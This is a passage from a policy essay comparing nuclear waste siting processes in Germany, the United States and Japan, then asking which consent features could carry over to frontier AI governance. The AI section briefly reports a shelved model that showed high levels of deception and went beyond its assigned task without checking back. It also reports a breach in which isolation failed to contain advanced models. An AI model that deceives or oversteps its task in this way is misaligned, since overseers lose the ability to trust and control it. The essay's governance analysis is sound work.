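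The argument for denying communities a veto is that Germany wants the safest site a comparison can find, and a veto could force it to accept a less safe one. This matters more in Germany, where geologists expect real differences between salt, clay and crystalline rock, than it did in Sweden, where SKB thought good rock was common. The argument against is Gorleben, where people had no veto but still made a lawful project extremely expensive for decades.

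So far the comparison has made its designers more credible. BGE excluded Gorleben in 2020, when it listed 90 areas covering about 54% of the country. According to ZDFheute's *Atommüll*, it cut this to less than 5% on 27 October 2026, and five states now have no areas under consideration. In its statement *BGE grenzt Endlagerregionen ein* (2026), Bürgerinitiative Umweltschutz Lüchow-Dannenberg, the citizens' group that fought Gorleben, welcomed the removal of the last clay formations in its district.

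BGE will propose regions for surface exploration at the end of 2027, and the Bundestag will then choose among them. The environment minister, Carsten Schneider, is preparing a bill to replace the original 2031 target for naming a site with a target of 2050 at the latest. The relative calm so far is weak evidence that Germans accept a search without a veto, because few towns yet have reason to think they will be chosen.

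### Yucca Mountain

The American programme also began by comparing sites. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to study several, and provided for a second repository so that one region would not take all the waste. According to News From The States, the act lets governors veto a proposed site, but Congress can override them. In 1987, with costs rising and candidate states protesting, Congress amended the act to cut the list to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no power reactors and little influence in Washington. Nevadans call the amendment the "Screw Nevada bill".

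Congress also offered the state money. Section 171 of the act (cited in U.S. House of Representatives, 2016) allowed Nevada to sign a benefits agreement worth US$10 million a year before the first spent fuel arrived and US$20 million a year afterwards. Nevada never signed the agreement, which would have required it to give up its right to object.

Nevada's governor vetoed the site in April 2002, and Congress overrode him that July. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration soon abandoned the project. In 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff finished their review and found that the design met the long-term safety requirements, though the department still lacked land and water rights. Nevada and other opponents had raised nearly 300 objections, and the regulator's judges have never ruled on most of them.

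RadWaste Monitor points out that Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, consents to the repository. If only the host municipality had a veto, as in Finland, the project might have passed. The siting was forced on the state but not on the county, so the usual description of Yucca Mountain as siting by force depends on whose consent one counts.

### The Nuclear Waste Negotiator

The 1987 amendments also created a voluntary alternative. A Nuclear Waste Negotiator, appointed by the president, would look for a state or tribe willing to host a repository or a "monitored retrievable storage" facility, a surface store that would hold spent fuel until a repository opened. Congress would have to approve any deal. The post stayed empty until August 1990. David Leroy held it until July 1993 and Richard Stallings from November 1993 until January 1995, according to Bowen's *Lessons from the Nuclear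 Waste Negotiator Era of the 1990s* (2024).

The Department of Energy offered study grants in stages. A community could receive US$100,000 to learn about the store, US$200,000 more if it stayed interested, and up to US$2.8 million once it was ready to negotiate and assess a site. A community could withdraw at any stage.

The counties' bids ended early. In Grant County, North Dakota, voters removed the commissioners who had applied. Wyoming's governor, Mike Sullivan, blocked Fremont County's bid in 1992, saying he could not rely on federal assurances. Utah's governor, Mike Leavitt, blocked San Juan County's the following year.

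A governor has no such power over a reservation, so the search came to focus almost entirely on Native American tribes. According to a chronology by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 20 tribes applied and the Negotiator approved 17. Four of those withdrew before the money arrived, and eight of the other 13 dropped out after the first grant. The remaining five included the Mescalero Apache of New Mexico and the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes in Utah. In 1993 Congress stopped the largest grants before any tribe had received one.

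Gowda and Easterling, in *Nuclear Waste and Native America*, trace how the process led to the tribes, which could happen without anyone targeting them. If governors can remove every county from a list, only land outside their control will be left, and much of it belongs to poor communities with a long history of federal promises. Easterling and Gowda (2000), in *Voluntary siting and equity*, conclude that a process meant to be fair "emerges substantially flawed".

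### Mescalero and Skull Valley

The two best-known tribal proposals outlived the Negotiator, because power companies took over the negotiations.

Mescalero leaders negotiated with a group of utilities over a nuclear waste store. In January 1995 the tribe's members voted 490 to 362 against it. Supporters petitioned for another vote, and in March the members approved the store by 593 to 372. Opponents said the leadership had put pressure on people between the votes. Whether or not it had, such a quick reversal is poor evidence of settled consent. The talks broke down in April 1996 over the contract.

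The Skull Valley Band had only about 120 members. In 1997 its leaders leased land to Private Fuel Storage, a consortium of utilities that wanted to store 40,000 tonnes of spent fuel there. Some members disputed the leaders' authority to agree, and Utah fought the plan throughout. The nuclear regulator granted a licence in 2006, but within months the Interior Department rejected the lease and the transport route. A court set those decisions aside in 2010, but the consortium gave up two years later.

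TallBear and a co-author question the usual account of Skull Valley as one more hazard placed on a poor minority community, and look instead at the history and politics behind the band's choice. They have a point, because a nation's right to refuse a store implies a right to accept one, which outsiders in effect deny when they call every acceptance exploitation. The criticism of the search itself is stronger, because the federal government let states protect their counties and then treated the interest of the remaining applicants as free choice.

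### American attempts since 2012

In January 2012 a commission appointed by President Obama recommended consent-based siting, run by a new organisation devoted solely to that work. Four senators from both parties introduced a bill to create one, *To establish a new organization to manage nuclear waste* (U.S. Senate, 2013), but Congress did not pass it. The Department of Energy went ahead under existing law and in 2023 awarded US$26 million to 13 groups to work with communities on consent. The Energy Communities Alliance lists some of the results, including Butte County's survey of 600 Idaho voters. This work was useful preparation, but it gave no community an offer to accept or refuse.

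Private companies meanwhile planned nuclear waste stores in New Mexico and just across the Texas border. New Mexico's environment department, NMED (2022), objected that neither had the state's consent. Since 1999, the state has hosted a federal repository for waste from nuclear weapons work. Congress had authorised US$20 million a year for the roads that the waste trucks use. The department says those payments stopped in 2012, while requests to extend the repository's life continued.

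The Trump administration started again in January 2026. Cai (2026), in *Trump offers states a deal to take nuclear waste*, reported that governors could compete for large investments in return for taking the waste. Winning states would host a "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus", which could combine fuel manufacture, reprocessing and the final disposition of spent fuel. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026), 26 states applied, and a campus could attract up to US$50 billion and create nearly 25,000 jobs. The department signed memorandums with five states in July. According to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*, the department said on 1 December that Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma would proceed to hosting agreements, but it gave no timetable.

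In *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, Portuondo (2026) describes politicians competing for something their predecessors avoided. Utah is now seeking a nuclear campus in Tooele County, where it once fought to keep spent fuel out of the Skull Valley reservation.

Governors used to block applications but now make them, and the gap in consent has moved to the local level. Oklahoma is negotiating before it has chosen a site. Focal News' *Oklahoma Moves Closer to Hosting $50 Billion Nuclear Campus* (2026) quotes Jeff Starling, a former state energy secretary, as saying that interested communities had "self selected", but the governor's office would not name them. In *Catching the Nuclear Waste Hot Potato* (2026), the Cherokee activist Pam Kingfisher objects that the governor volunteered the whole state and that people learned of it from the news.

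It is also uncertain what the states are agreeing to. KUER's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026) says the five finalists had agreed to accept waste from around the country, but a campaigner in Utah still hopes that legislators will keep other states' waste out. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nuclear State Outreach Plan Surfaces Old Waste Hurdle* explains that federal law still directs the department to Yucca Mountain, so a repository anywhere else would need a new law. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects welcomed the invitation to other states and called on Congress to pass such a law.

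### Which explanations hold up

| Search | Who came forward | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2008–13 | Copeland and Allerdale | County council refused |
| Britain, since 2018 | Five areas | Two councils left, NWS dropped one area, two remain |
| Germany, AkEnd plan | Nobody was asked | Parties and industry never agreed to the rules |
| Yucca Mountain | Nobody, though Nye County consents | State opposition, then a new president |
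| US Negotiator, 1990–95 | Four counties, 20 tribes | Governors, local voters, Congress |

Refusal by a government above the local level explains more of these cases than anything else. This explanation also fits Finland and Sweden, where no regional government could veto the site and municipalities dealt directly with the national government. Canada is harder to explain because its provinces are powerful, but the NWMO searched only in provinces with a stake in the nuclear industry, and Ontario owns the utility that produced most of the fuel. Regional governments seem to be manageable if they want the waste dealt with. Nevada and Wyoming had no power reactors and nothing to gain by helping. Cumbria fits less well, since it already had most of Britain's waste and still refused.

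Early money is a poor predictor of failure, although the collapses are also often blamed on implementers offering money before they had earned trust. The Negotiator's grants did attract accusations of bribery. However, the NWMO also paid communities from the start, and Eurajoki got its deal over Vuojoki manor a year before its council voted. Cumbria refused before anyone had named a sum, and Lincolnshire left a search that was already paying for local projects. The conditions attached to the money seem to matter more. The successful programmes paid communities to study a project they could still refuse, while section 171 offered Nevada money in return for giving up its veto.

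Changes in national policy did great damage in the United States, where Congress abandoned its own comparison of sites in 1987 and successive presidents have since reversed one another's decisions. Germany lost more than a decade in a similar way. Sweden's energy policy changed just as sharply, from a 1980 referendum for closing the reactors to plans for new ones, but SKB kept searching because it had one job, its own funding and owners who needed a repository whoever was in government. Posiva and the NWMO have the same advantages. The American implementer is a government department whose head changes with the president, which is a good reason to follow the 2012 commission's advice to create a separate organisation.

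The lack of an agreed verdict from a regulator is the weakest of the usual explanations. Cumbria voted without one, but so did Eurajoki and Ignace. At Yucca Mountain the regulator's staff reached a favourable conclusion, but it changed nothing because Nevada had by then been fighting the project for almost 30 years. A trusted regulator can reassure a community that is still undecided, but probably cannot win acceptance for a site that was imposed.

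Several of the refusals also reflected distrust of government promises. Sullivan doubted that Washington would keep its word, Cumbria wanted its right to withdraw written into law, and New Mexico had seen its road funding stop. Oskarshamn, by contrast, had reason to believe SKB would accept a refusal, because it had accepted Storuman's.

### When leaving is a good result

Some of the exits in this record were proper uses of the right to withdraw rather than failures. In South Holderness, it became clear within a month that the council did not want a repository, before anyone had drilled, much money had been spent, or residents had been through a long quarrel. If no community ever left a voluntary process, that would suggest that communities could not really leave. Lincolnshire's exit was also a proper use of the right, but it came after a greater burden on both residents and NWS. People near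 the proposed site had lived with the uncertainty for months, and NWS had spent years there.

The more candidates a search has, the more likely it is to succeed despite such exits. Suppose each area has a 30% chance of becoming the host, independently of the others. With five areas, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). With two it is 51%, and if the same council decides for both, it may be little better than 30%. Britain has no candidate outside Cumberland, so its search is much less able to withstand another refusal than Sweden's was.

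## Japan's literature surveys

Japan has found more willing places than Britain but has made less progress with them. Since 2020, five have accepted the first of three official surveys. The newest began on 15 October 2026, and none of the other four had reached the second survey by then, according to 荆 (2026), in *日本启动调查在东京附近设立核废料填埋场*. At four of the five sites, the governor of the prefecture (the tier of government above the municipality) opposes going further.

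### Three surveys over twenty years

Japan plans to reprocess its spent fuel and bury what is left. Reprocessing extracts the uranium and plutonium, and workers melt the remaining liquid waste into glass and seal it in steel canisters. Japan has 2,530 of these canisters and enough spent fuel to bring the total to about 28,000, according to 日本時事新聞's *常陸大宮市の「核のごみ」文献調査、市民説明会の資料公表 茨城県知事は次の段階に不同意* (2026). The government wants one repository, more than 300 metres down, with room for at least 40,000. Associated Press' *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026) reports that Japan is running out of space to store spent fuel.

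The Nuclear Waste Management Organization of Japan (NUMO), funded by the power companies, implements the programme. According to its own history of the programme, NUMO was founded in 2000 under the Final Disposal Act and made its first nationwide call for volunteers in 2002. The call drew one application, from the town of Toyo in 2007. Toyo's mayor had applied without the council's support and lost an election that April to an opponent, who withdrew the application.

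The act divides the search into three surveys, and the industry ministry (METI) attaches a grant to each of the first two.

| Survey | Length | Work | Maximum grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature survey | About 2 years | Reading maps, papers and records | ¥2 billion (roughly US$12 million) |
| Preliminary investigation | About 4 years | Drilling boreholes | ¥7 billion |
| Detailed investigation | About 14 years | Tests in an underground facility | Not yet decided |

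In the literature survey, about two dozen NUMO staff check existing documents for reasons to rule an area out, such as active faults, volcanoes, erosion or valuable minerals. They don't drill, and NUMO promises not to bring in radioactive waste during any of the surveys. The municipality keeps its grant even if the process stops. It must receive at least half of the money, and its neighbours can receive the rest.

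The act requires the minister to hear the opinions of the mayor and the governor before each later survey and to "fully respect" them, but it does not mention consent. In its written requests, the government has promised not to choose a site against the opinion of either. The governor's power to stop the search therefore depends on a promise, as Ignace's right to refuse did in Canada.

### Suttsu and Kamoenai

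Suttsu and Kamoenai are fishing communities on the west coast of Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, with fewer than 4,000 people between them. In August 2020, Suttsu's mayor, Haruo Kataoka, announced that he was considering applying for a literature survey. The town's population was shrinking, and he expected its income from municipal wind turbines to fall. In October, someone threw a firebomb at his house. He applied the next day, after consulting the council but without a formal vote. The council later narrowly rejected a petition for a referendum.

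In Kamoenai, the local chamber of commerce asked the village council to support a survey. The council agreed on 8 October 2020, METI made a formal request the next day, and the mayor accepted it at once. Kamoenai is close to the Tomari plant, so many residents were already familiar with the nuclear industry.

Hokkaido's governor, Naomichi Suzuki, compared METI's grants to slapping people in the face with bundles of banknotes. He cited a 2000 Hokkaido ordinance declaring that the island can hardly accept high-level waste. Shimamaki, the village next to Suttsu, and other nearby municipalities passed their own ordinances refusing radioactive waste. These could not stop the surveys because they apply only within each municipality, but they showed that the two applicants did not speak for the district.

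Suttsu's voters were divided. In October 2021 they re-elected Kataoka as mayor by 1,135 votes to 900, over an opponent who wanted to end the survey. By then the council had passed an ordinance requiring a local referendum before any boreholes are drilled, so residents should eventually vote on the second survey, though they never voted on the first.

NUMO took four years over the surveys instead of two. It delivered its reports in November 2024, proposing all of Suttsu for the second survey but only the southern part of Kamoenai, because much of that village is within 15 km of an old volcano. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, reports that NUMO held briefings in both communities and elsewhere in Hokkaido, including the capital, Sapporo.

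Critics doubt that NUMO's reports were thorough. Takano, in *NUMO's Problem-loaded Literature Survey Reports*, objects that NUMO completed its work without using the results of dating the Isoya lava in eastern Suttsu. The age matters because a volcano that was active recently enough would rule out the land around it. A literature survey is meant to catch such problems before anyone drills, so ignoring dates that scientists had already measured would be a serious omission, even if drilling could later settle the lava's age. According to NUMO (2024), METI's expert council had been more favourable, finding the draft reports well organised, though with room for improvement.

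The surveys have also raised the question of Indigenous consent, because the Ainu lived in Hokkaido before Japan annexed it in 1869. In *Ainu land rights in crosshairs as Hokkaido communities debate nuclear waste* (Lee, 2025), the musician Oki Kano, who is of Ainu descent, calls nuclear waste "a poison" with no place in Ainu philosophy. The Final Disposal Act provides for consulting a mayor and a governor but not the Ainu, who therefore have much less formal influence than Wabigoon Lake had in Canada.

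Two years after NUMO delivered its reports, neither place has moved on to boreholes.

### Genkai

Genkai, a town of about 5,000 in Saga prefecture in the south-west, was the first municipality with a nuclear power plant to accept a survey. In April 2024, three local business groups petitioned the council, which supported them by 6 votes to 3. METI made its request on 1 May, and the mayor, Shintaro Wakiyama, accepted nine days later.

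Money explains Genkai's decision less than it explains Suttsu's. Genkai already got more than half of its income from the nuclear industry, and Wakiyama denied wanting the grant. When he left office, he told KBC (*玄海町長「新町長のもとで判断を」 ”核のごみ”文献調査どうする？*, 2026) that he had accepted the survey to encourage other places to come forward.

Genkai was an odd choice on geological grounds. In 2017 the government published a colour-coded map of the country. According to *High-Level Radioactive Disposal Policy in Japan*, orange areas may be unstable deep underground, silver areas may attract drilling in future, and green areas are relatively likely to be favourable. Nearly all of Genkai is silver, because there may be coal under it. A literature survey can check whether the coal is there.

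Critics also objected to the speed of the decision. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2024) summarises an article that called Genkai's acceptance a "denial of democracy" and contrasted it with the way Finland chose its site. "Denial of democracy" is too strong, since elected councillors voted and the decision allowed only desk work. But the process took only about a month from petitions to acceptance.

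On 26 July 2026, Wakiyama lost his bid for a third term to Daisuke Hidaka, a former town official, on a turnout of 78% (埼玉新聞, *核ごみ調査認めた現職敗北*, 2026). The result does not show that voters rejected the survey, because a mayor can lose for many reasons. NUMO had not yet delivered its findings when Wakiyama left office in August, so the decision on the next survey fell to Hidaka. Saga's governor, Yoshinori Yamaguchi, has said the prefecture will not take on a new burden.

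### The government starts to ask

METI wants about ten survey sites that it can narrow down to one, according to Li (2026), in *全國第二例！日本經產省將申請在茨城縣調查核廢料最終處置場*. Too few municipalities have volunteered. In 2023 the council of Tsushima, an island city in Nagasaki prefecture, supported a survey, but the mayor refused. In 2026 METI began approaching municipalities that had not applied.

Nuclear News' *Japan to survey Pacific island for potential HLW repository* (2026) is about Minamitorishima, which belongs to the village of Ogasawara and lies about 1,200 miles from central Tokyo. It reports that the village's mayor, Masaaki Shibuya, told residents in April that the government should make the decision. He later refused to give a view on the second survey until METI had asked other municipalities as well.

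Minamitorishima has no permanent residents, only government staff, so the villagers whose mayor agreed to the survey live more than 1,000 km from the site. This makes consent easier to obtain but less meaningful, since the villagers would bear few of the burdens. The island covers only about 1.5 square kilometres, and METI's plans call for 6 to 10 square kilometres of tunnels, so most of the repository would have to lie under the sea.

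On 31 August METI asked Hitachiomiya, a city of 35,000 people about 110 km from central Tokyo, to accept a literature survey. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Asks Eastern City to Accept N-Waste Site Survey* (2026) called this the government's second such request to a community that had not asked first. METI said, however, that some residents had asked for a survey. It also cited the city's unused land and its location in a green area of the map.

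The mayor, Sadayuki Suzuki, heard from 16 councillors and accepted on 30 September. He argued that the waste was an urgent national problem, that a national project could help a city whose population had fallen by 30% in 30 years, and that knowing more about the ground would be useful in disasters. The survey began two weeks later, and the first public briefing followed on 23 November. Suzuki said at the briefing that the model answer about the survey's benefit would be disaster prevention, but that he would simply say it was money, according to *Eastern Japan City Holds Its 1st Briefing on N-Waste Survey* (2026).

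Ibaraki's governor, Kazuhiko Oigawa, had already said on 2 October that he would not agree to boreholes, and that neither a briefing from the mayor nor a local referendum in favour would change his mind. Ibaraki hosts a nuclear plant and stores 354 canisters of the waste, so he thinks a repository would give it too large a share of the burden. He has offered a site in Hitachiomiya for an experimental fusion plant, so he does not object to every nuclear project.

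METI has since approached a sixth place. 王 (2026) reports in *日媒：日本政府有意在宫崎县设立核废料填埋场* that METI officials visited Kushima, a city of about 14,000 in Miyazaki prefecture, on 23 October. The mayor said he had only listened and would consult the council if METI made a formal request. The governor said he had many questions.

| Place | Accepted | Who proposed it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
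| Suttsu | October 2020 | Mayor | Survey finished, no boreholes |
| Kamoenai | October 2020 | Chamber of commerce, then METI | Survey finished, no boreholes |
| Genkai | May 2024 | Business groups, then METI | New mayor will decide on the next survey |
| Minamitorishima | April 2026 | METI | Survey under way |
| Hitachiomiya | September 2026 | METI | Survey under way, governor opposed |
| Kushima | Not accepted | METI | No formal request as of October |

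### Whether the first step is too easy

The government argues that a literature survey commits a municipality to nothing. Residents of Hitachiomiya asked whether the mayor could decide before holding a public briefing. The city replied that the survey does not lead directly to a repository, that residents will have two years to discuss it, and that the process will stop if they are not persuaded. METI adds that a survey is useful even if nothing follows, because it improves public understanding and NUMO's skills. Sweden's feasibility studies worked in much the same way.

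This defence is partly fair. Few towns would ever begin if they had to be sure they wanted a repository before they could learn about one. The grants also have a reasonable purpose, since agreeing to a survey starts an argument that the town has to live with.

The geological work does not need anyone's permission, because NUMO reads documents that already exist. It could do this for the whole country, much as TVO did in Finland in the 1980s and BGE has done in Germany. A town's agreement mainly allows the grant and the local debate to go ahead. NUMO would probably alarm people if it published a list of suitable towns it had never asked, as SKB did with its early drilling in Sweden. But a national comparison would let residents know from the start how their town's rock compares with rock elsewhere, which is information none of the five surveys has provided.

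The grant is also large for a small place, and it isn't limited to the cost of studying the project. Two full grants would amount to more than ¥1 million for each resident of Suttsu and Kamoenai, compared with about ¥57,000 in Hitachiomiya. South Bruce's funding at least paid for consultants to review the NWMO's work. In Hitachiomiya, the mayor had to request the chance to hear independent experts as a condition of accepting.

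Hitachiomiya took 30 days to answer METI, whereas Oskarshamn took 17 months to answer SKB. Residents of Hitachiomiya had their first briefing 39 days after the survey began. 日本時事新聞 points out that the main text of the handout mentioned neither the grant nor the governor's refusal, though METI had given councillors a full page on how Suttsu and Kamoenai used their grants.

A governor's advance refusal also makes a town's acceptance weak evidence that it would host a repository. Suzuki can take up to ¥2 billion for Hitachiomiya knowing that no drilling will follow unless Oigawa changes his mind or leaves office. Accepting may still divide residents, who will argue about it for two years even though the governor has already decided.

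The governors have a reasonable claim to be heard, because a repository could affect fishing, farming and tourism well beyond one town, and Ibaraki's government has to plan evacuations around its nuclear plant. Cumbria's county council had a similar claim. METI could find out a governor's position before it pays a grant. If it had required a governor's agreement first, it would probably have lost four of its five surveys, but it would have spared those towns the quarrel and kept the money for places with a better chance.

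Some people would rather governors had no say. On 27 November Oigawa said that bringing the repository debate to Ibaraki was a real nuisance, according to 埼玉新聞's *核ごみ処分場議論「迷惑」* (2026). He also said it was very one-sided to call the requirement for a governor's agreement too strict. The law would let METI hear a governor's objection and go ahead anyway, as long as it could claim to have respected the objection. But METI has promised Hitachiomiya in writing that it won't do this, and Suzuki made that promise the first condition of his acceptance.

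## Which features could carry over to frontier AI

A repository has to lie under a particular prefecture, so a governor such as Ibaraki's can object to it. Frontier AI puts people at risk wherever they live, and its developers have asked almost none of them for consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares the situation to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger.

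### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear policy

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear power, but they have borrowed much more from nuclear safety than from nuclear siting, mainly the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers write one to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the idea has since become prominent in leading developers' safety policies. In Sweden, a council could read the regulator's review of the safety case before voting on the repository, but the AI proposals mostly adopt the safety case without giving a comparable body a vote.

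Other authors have borrowed the principle that experts should measure a risk and the public should decide whether to accept it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) attributes this principle to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, who thought a technologist's job in a democracy was only to quantify risks. The paper argues that American AI policy has moved away from this principle and now puts military priorities first.

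*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) builds the principle into a scheme for certifying AI systems. Before any testing, a public process, not the developer, must set δ, the failure rate that society will accept for a given use. This choice determines how much testing is needed. Under a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below δ requires about 3/δ independent tests without a failure, because (1 − δ)ⁿ must be at most 0.05 for n tests. A limit of one failure in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 such tests, and one in a million requires about 3 million.

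Häggström comes closest to addressing consent. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If the same rule applied to a technology that affects everyone, any one person could stop it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that a process individuals cannot opt out of should not be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical idea does not fit AI, but that companies still need democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue, a kind of election no country has held.

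Consent-based siting never met Hansson's standard of individual consent either. In South Bruce, 1,526 people voted against the repository and would have had to live with it if the NWMO had chosen their town. Host communities consent collectively, so the lack of individual consent does not rule out a similar approach for AI. The harder problem is finding a group that can give collective consent to frontier AI.

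### Siting features and their nearest counterparts

| Siting feature | Nearest AI counterpart in late 2026 | Could it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in stages | Companies' separate safeguards for research, internal use and release | Yes, starting before training |
| Lay decision after an independent safety verdict | Government testing institutes, but no lay decision | For general limits, not for each model |
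| Industry money for the public's experts | Outside assessors working inside OpenAI | Yes |
| Standing local bodies | No close counterpart | Yes |
| Published conditions for a yes | Developers' safety frameworks | Yes, if somebody else sets the limits |
| Bounded host community | None | No |
| Exit without harm | Choosing not to use a product | No |
| Competition among volunteers | States and towns that want data centres | No |
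| Payment to those at risk | Community benefits from data centres | Only for losses that someone can measure |
| A hazard that already exists | Models already in use | Mostly no |
| Settled physics | Early guidelines for safety cases | Not yet |

### Approval in stages

A Swedish town that agreed to boreholes had not agreed to any later stage of the project. AI companies already divide their work into similar stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research (when staff keep a model in an isolated computing environment), use inside the company, and release to the public.

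The danger can come earlier with AI, however. Boreholes harm nobody, and a repository holds no fuel until the last stage, but an AI model may be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolation was not enough to contain the strongest models. OpenAI said it had temporarily stopped training and testing its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Outsiders would therefore need a chance to say no before training, as well as before release.

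Concerns raised at a late stage can still matter. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

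Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this is better evidence that OpenAI's internal checks work than anything in a published policy. But OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself. In Finland, STUK held up Posiva's licence for more than two years, whatever Posiva wanted. Like a siting process, AI development has stages, but nobody outside the company can stop it between them. An essay written in January and published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) pointed out that Britain and the United States both have institutes that test AI models, but neither country had a binding rule that would make a company halt a release if an institute found serious danger.

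### A safety verdict before a lay decision

Östhammar's council voted after SSM had reviewed SKB's licence application. For AI, government testing institutes are the obvious bodies to do such a review, and they have some support from the industry. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its institute, CAISI, as the main federal body for frontier safety. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said after talks in Paris that the around 50 participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

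The agreement that followed in November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is much weaker than a licensing system. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the French safety group CeSIA said the document was too weak.

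None of these plans gives ordinary people a decision to make. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), however, proposes involving them through representative panels of citizens, who would hear balanced briefings from opposing sides and decide under published rules. South Australia's nuclear jury, which rejected the state's waste plan, is a precedent.

A jury could not do this for every model. Canada began its search in 2010 and took 14 years to choose Revell. GPT-6.1 Astra allowed far less time, since OpenAI announced its decision on 28 September and had planned to release the model in October. Hitachiomiya answered METI in 30 days, which was quick for a siting decision. A jury that started on the day of OpenAI's announcement and took as long would have finished on 28 October, when the model might already have been in use under the original plan.

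This pace is partly a choice. In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to a caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But even at half this pace, a panel would have to set general limits and leave individual models to the experts.

In Finland, Eurajoki's council agreed to a fixed amount of fuel, and Posiva had to seek a new agreement to add more. A public body could similarly approve AI models up to a stated level of capability and require a new decision before any developer went past it. Developers already define such levels. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that a model had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many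 well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided for itself that stronger safeguards would be enough for a release, but under a rule like Finland's it would have had to ask the public body first.

The limit would also have to cover all models together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept for continued AI development, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at the 35th. A company that released one model a month would reach that point in just under three years.

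Sweden's radiation limit applies to a whole repository rather than to each of its thousands of canisters, and AI has no equivalent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies mostly judge acceptable risk by capability thresholds, often without the safety margins called for in regulatory documents, and that methods for judging a system's overall risk are underdeveloped. Adding up the risks from several companies' systems would be even harder.

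### Money for critics and a body that remembers

Sweden's use of industry money to pay for critics would be the easiest feature to copy. The nearest AI counterpart began in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results provide real protection, and the assessors should see far more than any outsider could. But the arrangement depends on OpenAI's continued cooperation, much as South Bruce's consultants depended on a contract with the NWMO, and none of the four organisations represents residents or voters.

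A levy on frontier developers could pay for critics whom no company would invite. It need not be large. Östhammar's payment from the waste fund in 2018 was about 0.5% of what SKB received that year. By comparison, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Access would probably be a bigger obstacle than money. MKG could argue about copper because university scientists could test it themselves, but nobody outside OpenAI can run its unreleased models without permission. AI critics would therefore need a legal right of access as well as funding.

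Standing bodies would be almost as easy to set up. STORA, the partnership in Dessel, has followed one repository for more than 25 years, so its members can compare what the waste agency promised with what it did. Governments could create a similar body for each major AI developer, with members serving staggered terms of several years.

OpenAI's recent conduct shows why institutional memory would help. Constantin reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds, after a model had come close to one of them. The company may have had good reasons, since the July incident had exposed weaknesses that the old rules did not address. Still, a standing body could have published both versions side by side and asked the company to explain each change. South Copeland's experience suggests that such a body should choose its own members and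 have an explicit duty to scrutinise the company.

DemNext's *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* gives some evidence that lay members could follow the subject. The evidence comes from an assembly in New York where residents debated how the city should reuse data during the Covid-19 pandemic. The paper concludes that people can handle technical and ethical questions if they have enough time, information and support. DemNext promotes citizens' assemblies, so it would be likely to say this, but the record in Östhammar and Dessel also supports the conclusion.

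### Published conditions

South Bruce published 36 principles that the NWMO had to satisfy, so residents could see what consent depended on. Frontier developers now publish safety frameworks, partly because the law requires it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and serves as a public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice.

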